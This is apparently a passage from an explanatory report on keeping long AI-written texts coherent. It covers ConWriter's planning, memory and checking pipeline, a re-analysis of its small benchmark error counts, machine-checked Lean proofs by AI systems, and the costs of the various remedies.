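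Newer models seem to gain less from this kind of memory. In *ConWriter*'s tests of three models from 2026 at three target lengths, DOME raised the rate of detected errors in four of the nine settings and lowered it in the other five. A good record still seems to help in much longer stories. At 100,000 words, Wan and Chen's programs produced fewer contradictions with a structured record than with summaries.

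### How ConWriter combines planning, memory and checking

ConWriter, a system from August 2026, works with existing models and needs no extra training. It writes a story one scene at a time. Suppose that in the next scene, Mara's brother Jonas gives her the key to the boat shed. The system then goes through these steps:

1. It keeps a fixed memory of things that should not change, such as the premise, the rules of the story's world, the characters' traits and the style. A separate, changing memory covers past events, the current state of people and objects, relationships, dates and loose ends.
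2. It looks up the entries that matter for the scene and sets three kinds of conditions. Jonas must have the key before the scene, Mara must have it afterwards, and nothing in the scene may make her an only child.
3. It checks that the memory supports the conditions for the start of the scene. If Jonas lost the key two chapters earlier, the planned scene is impossible.
4. The model writes a draft, guided by the conditions and by reminders of mistakes that this particular model tends to make.
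5. The system checks the draft against the conditions and looks for other errors, for example in the timeline, the characters or the style.
6. If the draft says that Mara "had always wondered what it was like to have a brother", the model rewrites that sentence and leaves the rest alone. The system then checks the scene again, up to a set number of attempts.
7. Only an accepted scene updates the changing memory, so a mistake in a rejected draft can't become part of the record.

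In step 5, the system adds up the violations:

V = V(before) + V(after) + V(forbidden) + V(other errors)

It accepts the scene only if V is zero. It also runs extra checks on scenes with many sentences in which the model was uncertain. If a model's token probabilities aren't available, the system crudely estimates uncertainty from the variety of words and the amount of punctuation.

### The error counts behind ConWriter's scores

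On prompts from ConStory-Bench with a target of 3,000 words, ConWriter lowered GPT-5's CED, the number of detected errors per 10,000 words, from 0.314 to 0.068. That is a reduction of 78%, but each score comes from only 20 stories. The published averages make it possible to work out roughly how many errors the benchmark's checker found:

| Model and target length | CED, alone / ConWriter | Errors in 20 stories, alone / ConWriter | Average words, alone / ConWriter |
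|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 3,000 words | 0.314 / 0.068 | 2 / 1 | 3,296 / 5,155 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus, 3,000 words | 0.166 / 0.035 | 1 / 1 | 3,190 / 4,861 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 3,000 words | 1.066 / 0.134 | 8–10 / 1 | 4,517 / 3,643 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 6,000 words | 0.642 / 0.297 | about 11 / 4 | 8,274 / 6,820 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 12,000 words | 0.660 / 0.326 | about 16 / 8 | 12,106 / 12,564 |

GPT-5 made two detected errors on its own and one with ConWriter, a difference that could easily be chance. The error with ConWriter raised the average CED less because it was in a story of about 7,300 words. In a story of 3,200 words, it would have given an average CED of 0.16 instead of 0.068.

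For Qwen3.5-Plus, the number of errors didn't fall. The 79% reduction in CED comes entirely from the length of the story containing the error, which was about 14,000 words when the target was 3,000.

The results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash are much better evidence, because this model made more errors to begin with and longer stories can't explain the improvement. At 12,000 words, errors fell from 16 to 8 with ConWriter, but a split at least that uneven would occur about 15% of the time if ConWriter had no effect. Across all three lengths, errors fell from roughly 36 to 13, which is hard to attribute to chance. ConWriter may still be partly tailored to the benchmark, because it checks for the same broad categories of error that the benchmark counts.

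The researchers also tested ConWriter with parts removed, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the 3,000-word setting. CED rose from 0.134 to 0.750 without the changing memory, to 0.684 without the structured checks and to 0.546 without the uncertainty monitor. Each part seems to help, but the full system's score is based on a single error, and the reduced versions wrote stories about twice as long. The figures are too uncertain to show whether memory or checking contributed more.

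Repeated correction also caused problems. At 6,000 and 12,000 words, GPT-5 sometimes left reported errors in place, or fixed them but missed the required length. *ConWriter* therefore reports a result for the system with GPT-5 only at the shortest target length.

### Proofs with an outside checker

Mathematics can be checked far more reliably than fiction. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in enough detail that a computer can check every step. According to Scientific American, certification in Lean all but guarantees that a proof is correct.

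On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents under its direction had found a singularity in the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine reported that this result had passed a formal check in Lean. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that solving a certain logic problem, 3-SAT, takes exponential time, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). According to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the result came with a machine-checked Lean proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

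Checking each step as it is written can keep errors from accumulating. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and a model gets each one right with probability 0.9. Without correction, the chance that the whole proof is right is 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁶. If a checker catches every wrong step and the model can try again, the model still makes mistakes just as often, but it needs an average of only 1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.11 attempts per step, or about 1,111 for the whole proof. Real proofs are harder because a series of valid steps can lead to a dead end, so the system also has to search for a useful route.

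These proofs show that a system built on language models can produce a long, logically consistent argument when it can search and correct itself. They are weaker evidence that a model can write consistent prose in one pass, because a published proof follows many failed attempts.

Stories also lack a checker as reliable as Lean. The one in ConStory-Bench found 55% of planted errors. Even if a model fixed all of those, the other 45% would remain, and running the same checker again might not find them. Lean itself can't check whether a proof is readable, or whether a novel keeps its tone or reaches its climax too early.

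A result from May 2026 is closer to ordinary writing. OpenAI reported that a general-purpose reasoning model had solved an open problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős without being given a program for searching through proof strategies. Long arguments can therefore hold together without such a program, although a reasoning model can still try out and reject ideas before it answers. Without a formal check, experts have to establish that the argument is right, as OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) points out about the company's attempts at ten research problems.

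### What the remedies cost

Training is expensive once, while memory, checking and search add to the cost of every text:

| Remedy | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Training on long examples (LongWriter) | 6,000 long examples and one machine with 8 GPUs |
| Reinforcement learning (LongWriter-Zero) | 64 GPUs, after further training on 30 billion tokens |
| Adaptive outline and structured memory (DOME) | About 200 model calls and 4 hours for a 7,000-word story |
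| Memory, checks and repair (ConWriter) | 3 to 13 times as many tokens as direct writing |
| Search for the Navier-Stokes proof | About 10,000 agents for 88 hours, at a cost of millions of dollars |

The figures for the Navier-Stokes search come from The Next Web, whose article *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that writing the proof in Lean and verifying it took another 17 hours.

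Access to earlier text has the clearest benefit for coherence, because LongWriter's comparison kept the plan the same. It also takes little extra computation when the text fits in the window, although the model has to write the sections in order. Outlines add little computation and help a story follow its plot, but neither Re3 nor DOC shows that an outline alone reduces contradictions.

The benefit of checking depends on how good the checker is. Re3's weak detector made no clear difference, while ConWriter, which combines checking with memory and planning, removed more than half of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's detected errors. On five continuation prompts, ConWriter used an average of 496,000 tokens per story with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared with 63,000 for direct writing. The extra tokens may be worthwhile for a model that often contradicts itself, but with GPT-5 they reduced detected errors by at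 most one in 20 stories.
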